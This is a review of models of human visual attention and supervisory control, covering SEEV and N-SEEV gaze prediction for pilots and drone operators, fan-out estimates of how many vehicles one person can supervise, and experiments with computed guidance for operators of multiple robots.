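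The supervisor receives only the value of each task, which is the future reward predicted by that task's program, and a signal showing which task the eyes are on. It has no direct information about the road or the screen. While the eyes are on the screen, the driving program has to estimate the car's position from its last observation, and the estimate gets less certain. In training, the researchers cut off the program's view at random for 0.2 to 5 seconds, so it learned to predict less reward as uncertainty grew. As the value of driving falls, the supervisor eventually returns the eyes to the road. The eye movement takes another 0.2 seconds, and the driving program then needs several observations to estimate the car's position accurately again.

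This is close to Sheridan's problem, except that what the driver loses by looking now depends on the other task. Looking at the road delays the search, and the driver's knowledge of the road becomes outdated while they look at the screen. The best time to wait between looks at the road also depends on the situation. The value of the driving task falls faster at high speed, so glances at the screen should be shorter. It falls more slowly with lane centering, which steers to keep the car in its lane, so glances can be longer. In the model, glances at the screen are also shorter in curves than on straight roads.

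Jokinen and colleagues first compared the model with people who searched for a target on a screen while driving in a simulator. The eight conditions varied the speed (60 or 120 km/h), the number of items on the screen (six or nine) and whether the target was present. Across the condition averages, the model's fit (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.89 for the length of glances at the screen, 0.77 for the number of glances per search and 0.93 for the time per search. It was only 0.53 for how far the car strayed from its line, which the model sometimes underestimated. They had adjusted the model's noise settings using the same data, so these figures show how well the model can be made to fit.

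The second comparison used the same settings. The data came from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test cars on real roads in 2022 and 2023, and covered 27,676 sequences of touchscreen use on 7,511 trips. As the model predicted, drivers' glances at the screen were shorter at higher speeds and longer with lane centering on, and the fit was 0.97.

That number comes from only six averages, for three speed ranges with lane centering on and off. The typical error was 1.7, apparently in seconds, compared with 0.11 in the simulator. That is large for a glance, although Jokinen and colleagues say the model only slightly overestimates glances with lane centering and underestimates them without it. A high R² can occur with a large error if it measures only whether predictions and observations rise and fall together. The model therefore predicted the direction of the effects correctly on real roads but is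 less reliable for the length of a glance.

The simulated road had no other traffic, while the real drivers had to watch for cars and, at lower speeds, pedestrians. The model leaves out that drivers have a reason to look up sooner when they expect a hazard that lane centering cannot handle. Even the best strategy within the model does not guarantee safety. In a 14-second run that Jokinen and colleagues use as an illustration, the car went off the road after about 12 seconds even though the supervisor had finished its training.

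## The SEEV model of where people look and what they notice

SEEV, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues began developing in 2001, predicts where people look from four quantities: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Jokinen's simulated driver had to learn through many trials how much each task was worth, but SEEV works with rougher numbers, so a designer can use it to compare cockpit layouts on paper. A later extension, N-SEEV, also predicts whether people will notice a sudden change.

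### Four terms and their signs

Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, give the equation for the probability P that a person will look at a channel:

P = s × S − ef × EF + ex × EX + v × V

The capital letters stand for properties of the display and the person's tasks. The small letters are weights for how strongly each property influences the person.

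- Salience (S) has a plus sign because people tend to look at things that stand out. In MIDAS, a NASA program that simulates human operators, it ranges from 1 for a change with no increase in brightness to 4 for a flashing light.
- Effort (EF) has a minus sign because people avoid long movements of the eyes and head. MIDAS divides the angle to the channel by 90 degrees, up to a maximum of 1.
- Expectancy (EX) has a plus sign because people look where they expect something new.
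- Value (V) has a plus sign because people look at what matters for their tasks.

Expectancy comes from Senders's work, and modelers estimate it from a channel's bandwidth, counting only unpredictable change. An altimeter reading that falls at a constant rate during a controlled descent therefore has an expectancy of zero. Similarly, Senders and colleagues subtracted the intended descent from their Link trainer recordings.

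Value follows from the models of Carbonell and Sheridan, which assign a penalty to errors and a worth to information. To calculate a channel's value, the modeler multiplies each task's importance by the channel's relevance to that task and adds the results. In an example from Gore and colleagues, avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8 and keeping to the right speed and heading has an importance of 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5.

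An ideal observer would consider only expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2010), in *Identification of Pilot Performance Parameters for Human Performance Models of Off-Nominal Events*, call salience and effort "nuisance variables" because they draw people away from the best places to look. Salience helps only if the designer makes the valuable channels stand out. Effort may partly explain why the layout of the dials mattered so much in the 2018 replication of Senders's experiment.

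A channel in the SEEV equation does not become more urgent the longer it goes unobserved, as an instrument in Carbonell's queue does. Its expectancy is the same whether the person looked at it a second ago or a minute ago. SEEV is therefore closer to Senders's random observer, though with more influences on the choice, than to conditional sampling.

### An example with four drones

Suppose an operator has four displays in a row, each showing the status of one drone. An analyst ranks the drones from 1 to 4 by how often their readings change, and again by how much a missed problem would matter. All the weights are 1 and no warnings are showing. The sum for each display is its attractiveness, and dividing it by the total for all four displays gives the probability that the operator looks there next.

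| Drone | Expectancy | Value | Looks, from expectancy alone | Looks, from expectancy and value | Looks, with effort included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, landing at a depot | 4 | 3 | 40% | 35% | 45% |
| B, filming an empty field in gusts | 3 | 1 | 30% | 20% | 18% |
| C, cruising over a town | 1 | 4 | 10% | 25% | 24% |
| D, searching a hillside | 2 | 2 | 20% | 20% | 13% |

Drone C's readings hardly change, so a model based only on bandwidth would give it a tenth of the looks. Including value raises its share to a quarter.

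Effort depends on where the eyes are now. In a simple scheme that Gore and colleagues describe, staying on the same display has an effort score of 0, moving to the next display has a score of 2, and moving past a display has a score of 3. With effort included, the four panels score 7, 2, 2 and 1 for an operator looking at drone A. The next look has a 7/12 (58 percent) chance of staying on A and only an 8 percent chance of going to D. Repeating the calculation from each of the other panels gives the long-run shares in the last column. Drone D loses most because its panel is at the opposite end of the row from the most attractive one.

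If repeated looks at the same panel count as one glance, the shares are more even, at 34, 22, 27 and 16 percent.

If a flashing warning adds 4 to drone D's score while the operator is looking at A, the chance that the next look goes to D rises from 8 to 31 percent. The extra 4 points remain until the operator looks at D.

Expected-value theory would multiply expectancy by value instead of adding them. In this example, that would raise drone A's share, before effort is taken into account, from 35 to 52 percent. Wickens and his colleagues chose to add, so the model still predicts some looks at a valuable channel when nobody expects anything to happen there. Multiplying by an expectancy of zero would cancel the value completely.

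### Tests with pilots

*Attentional Models of Multitask Pilot Performance Using Advanced Display Technology* (Wickens, Goh and colleagues, 2003) is the best-known early test. Twelve instrument-rated pilots flew a realistic simulator while watching for other aircraft through the window. They received air traffic control information about traffic and their own flight by voice, on a display, or both, and had to read the messages back. Pilots did slightly worse with the display than with voice because reading it kept their eyes down in the cockpit, and having both gave no benefit.

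A model using only expectancy and value accounted for 94 percent of the variance in where the pilots looked, and 90 percent in a second experiment. The researchers had derived the model from an earlier experiment, so this was a fairer test than the one in the Link trainer, where the researchers adjusted the model to each pilot.

The model fit less closely in a more automated cockpit. In *NT-SEEV*, Wickens, Sebok and colleagues (2009) compared the model with pilots' scanning in a Boeing 747 simulator. Predicted and observed attention correlated at 0.85, so the model explained about 72 percent of the variance.

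Like the Link trainer comparison, these tests covered only each display's share of attention and not the timing of glances.

Experts seem to scan closer to the model's optimum than less skilled operators do. *Discrete task switching in overload* (Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria, 2015) cites two studies that found this. The difference makes sense if experience teaches people which displays change often and which ones matter. But the comparison is partly circular if experts also supply the model's numbers, because their judgment then helps define the optimum.

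### Choosing the numbers

Analysts could in principle measure bandwidth, but they often rank it instead. In MIDAS, they rate each display's expectancy as none, low, moderate or high, and the program converts the ratings to 0, 0.333, 0.666 and 1. They rate task importance and display relevance on the same scale.

A ranking gives the order of the items but not how far apart they are. In the example, the analyst might think that each rank is worth twice as much as the one below it. The values would then be 1, 2, 4 and 8 instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Before accounting for effort, drone C would get 36 percent of the looks and drone A 32 percent, so C would overtake A with the ranking unchanged.

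Gore and colleagues argue that SEEV is still less prone to analysts' errors than the method it replaced in MIDAS, in which an experienced pilot filled in a table of probabilities for every display and phase of flight. With SEEV, the analyst does not have to rewrite the probabilities whenever a task changes. But the analyst can still adjust the model a great deal by setting a different expectancy for each display, procedure and operator.

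Some information sources have no natural value for bandwidth. The contents of an electronic flight bag, a screen that replaces a pilot's paper charts and manuals, do not fluctuate like an instrument reading. When Gore and colleagues added one to a simulated cockpit, they gave it a bandwidth of 0.5 to represent how much information it contained. That may be a sensible choice, but it is not bandwidth in Senders's sense.

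If an analyst chooses the numbers after seeing the scanning data, a good fit is open to the same objection as Carbonell's tuned model. The 2003 test avoided this problem. The designer of an unbuilt cockpit or drone station could try several plausible sets of numbers and trust only the conclusions that hold for all of them.

### From a scan pattern to a noticing time

SEEV predicts routine looking. N-SEEV, which Steelman-Allen, McCarley and colleagues (2009), in *N-SEEV*, presented, adds a sudden change and predicts how many eye movements it takes to reach it. The simulation works in five steps:

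1. The analyst gives each area of the display a value and a bandwidth between 0 and 1. SEEV uses them to move a pair of simulated eyes around the display, with two fixations per second. (A fixation is one pause of the eyes, and a glance can contain several.)
2. The analyst supplies pictures of the display before and after the change. A program adapted from Laurent Itti and Christof Koch's model of visual salience calculates how much the change stands out.
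3. The change appears while the eyes are scanning. It attracts them more strongly if it is salient and close to where they are pointing. The analyst can narrow the simulated field of view to represent stress or a heavy workload.
4. The program counts the fixations until the eyes land on the change.
5. The program repeats this 1,000 times. The eyes are in a different place each time the change appears, so the result is a whole range of noticing times. If the eyes have not reached the change within 15 fixations, or 7.5 seconds, the program counts it as missed.

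The cut-off has a large effect on the miss rate. Suppose each fixation has a 6 percent chance of landing on the change. The probability of missing it is then 0.94¹⁵, or 40 percent, with a cut-off of 15 fixations, and 29 percent with a cut-off of 20. Gore and colleagues call the cut-off "somewhat arbitrary". They tried both numbers and kept 15 because it fitted the data better. It had also worked best in an earlier experiment.

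That earlier experiment, by Nikolic, Orr and Sarter, tested whether people noticed changes in a simulated flight mode annunciator, a small display that shows what the autopilot is doing. N-SEEV's estimates of noticing time and accuracy correlated above 0.95 with the results across conditions, but the modelers had run the simulation repeatedly to find the best-fitting settings, so this was more calibration than prediction. Steelman, McCarley and Wickens (2011), in *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces*, later found that the model could also predict how an alert's color, its distance from the center of vision and moving visual noise affected detection.

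### Surprises in the cockpit

People in these experiments were waiting for something to appear, but pilots may not be. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) tested the model on events that pilots had little or no reason to expect. It pooled 25 simulator studies of events such as another aircraft straying onto the runway or a warning light coming on. Pilots missed 32 percent of the events on average.

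The researchers separated surprising events, which were the first or only failure in an experiment, from unexpected ones, which followed an earlier failure. They represented this difference by setting the event's bandwidth to 0 or 0.2. They also compared events outside the window with events in the cockpit, and flights with and without a *highway-in-the-sky* display, which shows the pilot the path to follow in three dimensions.

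| Condition | Predicted miss rate | Observed miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Truly surprising, outside | 39% | 50% |
| Unexpected, outside | 29% | 23% |
| Unexpected, in the cockpit | 48% | 41% |
| Truly surprising, outside, with highway display | 41% | 55% |
| Truly surprising, outside, without highway display | 28% | 33% |

The model got the direction of all three effects right. It also gives a reason why the highway display did harm. In the simulation, this display raised the share of time spent looking at the main attitude instrument from 21 to 35 percent and cut the share spent looking outside from 20 to 10 percent.

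The sizes are less convincing. The correlation between predicted and observed miss rates was 0.73, but Wickens and colleagues counted the second row twice by using it in two comparisons. Without the repeat, the correlation is about 0.67, from only five points. The predictions in the table are wrong by 9 percentage points on average, and a guess of 40 percent for every condition would have been wrong by 10. Nobody could have known to guess 40 percent beforehand, but the comparison shows that we can learn little about the model's accuracy from these data.

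The model also underestimated the effect of surprise. It predicted that pilots would miss 10 percentage points more of the truly surprising events outside the cockpit than of the other events there, but the observed difference was 27 points. Wickens and his colleagues suggest that this may be because more of the flights with truly surprising events used a highway display, which would have raised the miss rate anyway. They also suggest that the first failure may be different in kind, because until then the pilot does not know that failures can happen. If so, the model cannot capture the change by lowering a number from 0.2 to 0. Inside the cockpit, pilots missed 41 percent of both kinds of event, which surprised the researchers.

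The predictions were not fully independent of the data. For most of the studies, Wickens himself decided which instruments had been in use. The team tried bandwidths of 0.1 and 0.2 for unexpected events and chose 0.2 because it fitted the data better. Gore and colleagues give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points for each predicted miss rate, but this covers only chance variation between simulation runs, not uncertainty about the numbers the analyst entered.

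#### Rare events away from the center of vision

Gore and colleagues then changed the location and appearance of the event. The predicted miss rate was 22 percent for a dull change of color on the attitude instrument, in the middle of the panel, and 57 percent for the same change low in the cockpit, between two seldom-used displays. An amber or red alert on the attitude instrument lowered the rate only from 22 to 18 percent. If something disappeared from that instrument instead of appearing, the predicted miss rate was 60 percent.

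They also simulated future cockpits, for which they had no observed miss rates to compare with the predictions. Using an electronic flight bag during an approach raised the predicted miss rate for events outside from 44 to 51 percent, and raised the rate for events between two displays low in the cockpit by slightly more. When pilots had to watch a traffic display to keep their own distance from other aircraft, the model predicted that they would miss 52 percent of truly surprising events outside. If they also had to deal with an engine failure, which the researchers represented by narrowing the field of view, the predicted miss rate rose to 83 percent. These figures all assume one pilot, whereas airliners have two.

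I would trust these predictions more for comparing designs than for estimating how often real pilots will miss something.

 Comparisons between locations all use the same cut-off, so a poor choice of cut-off distorts them less than it distorts the miss rates themselves.

### Learning to predict gaze on a drone display

A program can learn where people look from eye-tracking recordings, without an analyst having to supply the numbers. Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, used such a program to decide when a display should highlight something for a person overseeing four delivery drones. The display shows 32 values, eight for each drone, such as speed, battery level and whether the rotors work.

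Their gaze predictor is a *saliency model*, a neural network that estimates from images of the screen how likely people are to look at each part. Members of the team had fine-tuned it in earlier work for changing displays of this kind. It assigns higher probabilities to highlighted icons or, when nothing is highlighted, to the icons that real users looked at often.

A second program learned when to highlight by reinforcement learning. At each step of the simulation:

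1. The drones' values change.
2. The program chooses which of the 32 icons to highlight, if any.
3. The saliency model gives each icon a probability of being the next one the user looks at, and the simulator picks one at random according to these probabilities.
4. The simulated user learns the current value of that icon and keeps the old values for the other 31.

The program loses points for every difference between what the user believes and the true value. An error about a rotor counts 100 times as much as an equal error about the distance to the drone's destination. The program also loses 500 points for each step that a highlight is shown. If the user wrongly believes that a rotor works, the program loses 100 points per step, so showing a highlight for one step raises its score only if it shortens the error by more than five steps. Sheridan similarly assigned a penalty to each look.

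In one example, a drone encountered dangerous wind just as its failed rotor recovered. The program highlighted the rotor. The simulated user looked at the wind speed and then at the rotor. The program then removed the highlight and did not highlight the wind speed, because the user had already looked at it. A simple rule that highlights every critical value for five seconds would have drawn attention to the wind unnecessarily. In other cases, the program failed to highlight something when it probably should have.

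Klößner and colleagues judged the program by examining examples like these and did not report how often it did better than a fixed rule. No one used the adaptive display, so the study did not measure whether highlights helped people detect problems. The researchers plan to test that next.

Unlike SEEV, the saliency model does not need an analyst to rank the displays, but it has to be trained on recordings of people using a similar screen, and it may predict gaze poorly on a new one. It also has no separate term for value. If users in the recordings often neglected an important icon, the model would predict that neglect. This is correct for predicting gaze, but a designer would need another source to find out where users should look. With SEEV, an analyst can easily compare where users are likely to look with where they should look, by removing salience and effort from the equation and seeing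 how the shares of attention change.

### Looking without noticing

The simulated user in the drone study learns a value perfectly the moment the eyes land on it. In N-SEEV, an event similarly counts as noticed if the eyes reach it in time and as missed otherwise. Real people can look straight at something and fail to notice it, which is called *inattentional blindness*. They can also notice something from the corner of the eye, as one person did in the pilot test for the 2018 dial experiment.

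A head-up display projects flight information onto a transparent screen in front of the window, so a pilot can read it while facing outside. In the studies that Wickens and colleagues pooled, pilots with a head-up display missed 36 percent of events outside, compared with 27 percent for pilots without one. Facing outside was evidently not enough to ensure that pilots noticed these events. Gore and colleagues think the symbols on the display hid the events among clutter, and they left this effect out of their test because N-SEEV could not easily represent it. Some of the misses may still have been failures to look, because the pooled rates do not show whether the pilots' eyes landed on the events.

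MIDAS deals with part of the problem by separating looking from perceiving. SEEV moves the simulated eyes, and another part of the program uses the length of the look and the visibility of the object to determine what the person perceives. In poor visibility, a simulated pilot may detect an aircraft on the ground but be unable to identify the airline's logo, no matter how long they look. This method accounts for objects that are hard to see, but not for a clearly visible object that the pilot looks at while thinking about something else.

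Expectations also affect what people notice. In *Great expectations* (2013), participants steered a target by hand while watching for alerts on displays to the side. The researchers varied how much the alerts stood out, how far they were from the center of vision and how likely they were to appear in each place. Participants missed more alerts in unlikely places and took longer to detect the ones they caught. Clutter and distance from the center of vision also impaired detection more in those places.

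This supports giving expectancy a role in noticing as well as in routine scanning. However, people also tend to look less often at places where they expect nothing, so participants may have missed these alerts either because they did not look or because they looked without noticing. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to count only the alerts that participants looked at and check whether they still missed more in the unlikely places.

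## From instrument scanning to estimates of how many vehicles one person can supervise

Senders's rule allowed more instruments in a cockpit as long as their combined load stayed below 100 percent of the pilot's time. In 2003, robotics researchers published a nearly equivalent rule for fan-out, the number of vehicles that one person can supervise.

### Fan-out as a sum of loads

Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, credit the rule to Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and a colleague named Wood, who described a robot by two times. *Interaction time*, IT, is the time the operator spends on the robot each time it needs attention. *Neglect time*, NT, is how long the operator can then leave it alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. For identical robots,

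fan-out = (IT + NT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a drone needs 10 seconds of attention and can then fly by itself for 50. During those 50 seconds the operator has time for five other drones, so the fan-out is 6.

Adding up loads gives the same answer. Each drone takes 10 seconds out of every 60, an attentional load of one sixth. N drones fit if

N × IT/(IT + NT) ≤ 1

and the largest N that satisfies this is the fan-out. If the drone were a dial, it would have a glance rate of one per 60 seconds, a glance duration of 10 seconds and a revisit interval of 50 seconds. Adding loads also works for a mixed fleet, which the fan-out equation does not cover. A larger drone that needs 20 seconds of attention and then flies alone for 60 has a load of 25 percent, so one operator could in principle supervise two of these and three of the smaller ones.

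Researchers still use fan-out. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, July 2026) describes a mixed-reality headset display that shows the operator a miniature city with drones inspecting its buildings. The researchers used fan-out to decide which fleet sizes to test. Each drone needed three kinds of attention. The researchers used the mission design to estimate how often each kind was needed, and preliminary trials to estimate how long it took. The last column shows the frequency multiplied by the duration.

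| Interaction | How often, per drone | Seconds each time | Load per drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching after a recharge | Every 526 s | 5.0 | 0.95% |
| Changing the route | Every 1,050 s | 50.9 | 4.85% |
| Flying by hand after a warning | Every 1,050 s | 38.1 | 3.63% |

Each drone takes a total of 9.4 percent of the operator's time, so 10.6 drones would fill it. Xu and colleagues got the same figure by dividing the average interval between interactions, 263 seconds, by their average length, 24.81 seconds. They then tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones, which by this calculation need 47, 94 and 141 percent of the operator's time. Pilots could still run 15 drones because they left more of the work to the autopilot. Xu and colleagues call 10.6 an upper bound for reliable automation and consider 5 to 10 drones the practical range.

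Both ways of calculating fan-out assume a perfect schedule. Nehme and Cummings point out that the vehicles have to ask for help one at a time, and the operator must respond instantly and always pick the right vehicle. An operator at the limit also has no spare time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance got significantly worse once people were busy more than 70 percent of the time. With a 70 percent ceiling, the operator in the first example could supervise four drones instead of six.

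### Whose ideas the vehicle researchers used

Fan-out closely resembles Senders's load sum, but neither Senders nor Carbonell appears in the references of Cummings and Mitchell, of Xu and colleagues, or of *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011), an article on choosing which robot to help next. This suggests that fan-out developed independently of Senders's work. Anyone who divides the time available by the time each job takes will arrive at the same calculation.

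The citations show the influence of the single-channel theory of attention. Cummings and Mitchell state that people can solve only one complex problem at a time, and cite a 1951 report on air traffic control edited by Paul Fitts, who was filming pilots' eyes in the same period. Nehme and Cummings cite Broadbent and Welford for the same point.

Sheridan directly influenced research on supervising multiple vehicles. He coauthored *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), the first report on the experiment that Cummings and Mitchell later published. Crandall and colleagues cite Tulga and Sheridan's experiment with moving blocks and compare their own operators' scheduling errors with those of Tulga's participants.

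Bertuccelli and Cummings, in *Operator Choice Modeling for Collaborative UAV Visual Search Tasks*, trace the idea of the operator as the server of a queue to models of air traffic controllers, not to Carbonell's model. In their own version, people search drone pictures for targets. Earlier data showed that operators became less likely to find the target the longer they searched a picture, so Bertuccelli and Cummings let them return a difficult picture to the queue and look again later. This can improve accuracy and shorten the average search, but they concluded that operators may need help to use second looks well.

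Estimates of how many vehicles one person can supervise use neglect time instead of the bandwidth from models of instrument scanning. Neglect time plays a similar role because it determines how soon the operator must return to a vehicle, but it depends on the vehicle's automation and surroundings rather than on the frequencies in a signal.

### Vehicles that wait

A drone that needs help may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one. It may also wait because the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell added both waits to the fan-out equation:

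fan-out = NT/(IT + queue wait + unnoticed wait) + 1

They write each wait as a sum over every queue and every lapse of awareness. The formula makes sense only if the waits and the interaction time cover the same period, such as one cycle of one vehicle. If the drone in the first example waits 5 seconds per cycle for a busy operator, its fan-out falls from 6 to 50/15 + 1, or 4.3. If it also waits 10 seconds for the operator to notice it, the fan-out falls to 50/25 + 1, or 3.

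The new formula differs from a sum of loads in how it treats waiting. A waiting drone takes up none of the operator's time and needs help less often, so a sum of loads would allow more drones as waiting increased. With 15 seconds of waiting, each cycle lasts 75 seconds and the operator works for 10 of them, so seven drones would fit. That is a bad reason to add a seventh drone, since every drone would spend a fifth of its time waiting for help. Cummings and Mitchell avoid this result by counting a vehicle's waiting as if it were interaction. They intend the answer as an upper limit, not a prediction of exactly how many vehicles someone could control.

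The waits also depend on the number of vehicles, because a single drone never has to queue for the operator's attention, while six may form a long queue. Someone who puts waits measured with four vehicles into the formula therefore assumes they would be the same for whatever number of vehicles it gives.

#### The four-aircraft simulation

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits in a simulated attack on enemy air defenses. Twelve people, most of them officers or trainee officers, each supervised four highly automated aircraft. The aircraft flew planned routes, and the operator changed the plans when something unexpected happened, such as a new threat appearing on the map. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13.

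Each participant used one of four versions of the display, with only three people per version. The "manual" version listed the schedule in a table and the "passive" version drew it as a timeline. The "active" version also highlighted periods when several aircraft would need the operator at once and suggested changes. In the "superactive" version, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

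Interactions took an average of 81.5 seconds, waits in the queue 35.0 seconds and unnoticed waits 263.7 seconds, apparently in total per session. Cummings and Mitchell count the interaction itself as waiting, because the aircraft is still in trouble while the operator works on it. Unnoticed waits made up 63 percent of the total waiting time in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one.

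Including the waits lowered the estimated number of aircraft by 36 to 67 percent in the harder session. The reduction was smallest with the superactive display, but Mitchell and colleagues report that operators with this display more often let an aircraft destroy a friendly target. Operators did badly with the active display, although the researchers had expected it to help. They became absorbed in fixing the busy periods that the computer predicted and missed what was happening at the time. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these operators were not effectively controlling even the four aircraft they had.

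These percentages come from a handful of people using automation that is now more than 20 years old. Mitchell and colleagues first reported the experiment in June 2005. The more lasting result is that the original fan-out equation leaves out the largest wait.

#### Where looking comes in

Queueing theory can estimate how long a vehicle waits for a busy operator, but not how long a problem goes unnoticed, because that depends on where the operator looks.

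Suppose the only sign of trouble is a number on the drone's status panel, and the operator looks at that panel at regular 20-second intervals. A problem that starts at a random moment goes unseen for 10 seconds on average, the figure in the example above. If the operator looks just as often but at random times, the average delay is 20 seconds, because a problem is more likely to start during a long gap between looks than during a short one. The fan-out then drops from 3 to 2.4. So the timing of glances, which most tests of the scanning models ignored, affects how many vehicles a person can supervise. If a warning light comes on, the delay depends instead on how soon the operator notices it, which N-SEEV is meant to predict.

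Cummings and Mitchell inferred unnoticed waits from mouse clicks and time stamps rather than from a model of looking. They counted the time when an aircraft had a problem and the operator took no action. This would have included time when the operator had seen the problem and was thinking about which aircraft to select, so the true unnoticed waits may have been shorter than the published ones. An eye tracker could have identified some of the cases where the operator had already seen the problem.

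### Simulating the operator's attention

A formula can't easily represent an operator's habits, so the MIT group turned to *discrete event simulation*, in which a program jumps from one event to the next. In Nehme and Cummings's version, vehicles produce problems that join a queue, and a simulated operator works on them one at a time.

They divided the operator's strategy into four parts: how long to leave each vehicle alone, how long to spend on it, which one to serve next, and whether to simplify the job by treating several vehicles as a group. An operator who keeps interfering with the autopilot shortens the neglect time, and one who insists on drawing routes that the computer could plan lengthens the interaction time. Neglect time and interaction time, the quantities in the fan-out equation, therefore describe the person as well as the machine. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for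 Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, argues that older fan-out models are too optimistic partly because they mix up the two.

When Nehme and Cummings replaced identical vehicles with a mixed team in the simulation, the effect depended mostly on how busy the operator became. Some mixed teams did better because they left the operator with less to do.

Nehme (2009), in *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, extended the simulation to include lapses of awareness and compared it with data from people who supervised mixed teams in an online game. The simulation predicted that certain design changes would cut the vehicles' average wait by 30 percent. Nehme then made some of these changes and confirmed the predicted benefit in further experiments, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data because the prediction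 came first. In the simulation, waits also grew longer when the time needed for different tasks varied by more than 40 percent, because one long task holds up all the short ones behind it.

Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact*, found that vehicles lost more time to the operator's inattention when the operator was busier. Adding this measured relationship to the simulation helped it reproduce the data and predict results for other teams more accurately. The relationship gives the average delay for a given level of busyness, but does not predict which vehicle the operator will overlook. A model like SEEV could in principle help predict that, since it estimates each panel's share of the looks.

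*Adaptive Attention Allocation in Human-Robot Systems*, by Srivastava, Surana and Bullo, assumes that people work slowly when they have too little to do as well as when they have too much. In their 2012 example, a task takes about twice as long when the operator is at 90 percent of maximum busyness as at 50 percent. The program selects which camera picture the operator should see, how long to spend on it and when to rest. Senders asked similar questions about how often and for how long to look at a dial. The paper's examples are calculations rather than tests with people.

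#### More robots, lower scores

Crandall and Cummings (2008), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, built a simulation from four measured parts:

- how a robot's situation changes while the operator is working on it;
- how it changes while the operator is away;
- how long the operator takes to decide which robot to help next;
- which robot the operator chooses.

The first two parts are more detailed versions of interaction time and neglect time, and the last two describe attention. The researchers tested the simulation with 64 people who ran a simulated search-and-rescue mission. Using data from one version of the task, the simulation predicted reasonably well how the score would change with a different interface or more capable robots.

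In the basic version, operators scored best with between four and six robots and did worse with eight. This result comes from simulated robots in 2008 and depends on how the operators behaved. Someone with eight robots could have left two parked and scored as well as with six, but only a few people did this.

### Computing where the operator should look

If operators with eight robots did badly because they chose the wrong ones to help, a computer might choose better. Crandall and colleagues tested this idea with the same mission in an experiment published in 2011.

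The operator had eight minutes to collect as many of 22 objects as possible from a building whose layout was unknown at the start. A robot had to reach an object, pick it up and carry it out. Before the robot could pick anything up, the operator had to find a named city on a map, a task that stood in for examining a video picture. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still in the building at the end.

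Data from 16 people showed that those supervising eight robots sent too many into the building, including late in the mission, and then spent the last minute trying to get them out, even though they were carrying nothing.

#### Finding a better strategy

The researchers kept three parts of the simulation and replaced the fourth, the operator's choice of robot. Each strategy set a list of priorities for each of the eight minutes, such as "first help robots that are ready to pick something up, then robots with no destination". With 24 possible lists per minute, there were about 110 billion strategies. The researchers searched these with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best candidates.

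The winning strategy gave low priority to sending robots into the building during the last three minutes. It also had operators spend less time adjusting routes in the middle of the mission, and more on things the robots could not do alone. It gave top priority to adjusting routes in the first minute, when most people were busy sending robots in, and the researchers could not see why that would help. According to the simulation, an operator with eight robots who followed the strategy would score nearly three points more, collecting over one extra object and losing fewer than half as many robots.

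#### Testing it on people

Twelve new people then ran the mission with eight robots in three modes. In Manual mode they chose which robot to help. In Guided mode they still chose, but the screen highlighted the robots the strategy recommended. In Auto mode they pressed a "Next" button and the computer picked the robot, although they could switch off a recommendation they disliked.

| | Manual | Guided | Auto |
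|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the computed strategy | About 50% | About 60% | Over 95% |
| Extra time per interaction, compared with Manual | – | About 0.6 s | About 1.6 s |

Choosing at random would have matched the strategy about 30 percent of the time.

The expected improvement did not appear. People scored slightly lower in Auto mode than in the other two, but the differences among the three modes were far from statistically significant (p = 0.61). The simulation's predictions for Auto mode were also wrong, for two reasons.

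The first was an accident. Someone had upgraded the computer since the earlier study, and the new mouse wheel was more sensitive. People now found cities on the map in 15 seconds instead of 20, which raised scores substantially. The researchers put the new search time into the simulation, but it still overestimated how many objects people would collect.

The second reason was that when the computer picked the robot, people needed extra time to work out what it was doing and what it needed. An operator who picks a robot has usually looked at its situation already. The simulation had assumed that interactions would take as long as before. Its predictions agreed with the results once the researchers entered the longer times, but they had those times only because they had already run the experiment.

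#### Guiding instead of dictating

Crandall and colleagues concluded that a computed strategy should guide operators, not dictate to them. A small change in equipment had made the predictions inaccurate, and real missions have many more surprises than a laboratory. Letting operators ignore bad recommendations limits the damage. Participants also disliked losing control. Eight of the twelve liked Guided mode best and eight liked Auto mode least, though participants rated their workload lowest in Auto.

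The evidence for guidance is weaker than the evidence against dictation. Guided mode did not produce significantly better scores than Manual mode, though with 12 participants the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate benefit. Three-quarters of the participants did not think the recommendations were ideal or important. The main evidence for guidance is that several participants said the highlighting drew their attention to a robot they would otherwise have missed, which would shorten the unnoticed waits that Cummings and Mitchell found so harmful.

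### A drone adviser from 2025

A later experiment found a clearer benefit from advice. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, gave one operator six simulated drones that searched a town for missing people. The drones flew their search patterns and reported possible sightings. The operator confirmed or rejected each sighting and dealt with drones that got stuck. A program suggested up to three next actions, which the operator was free to ignore.

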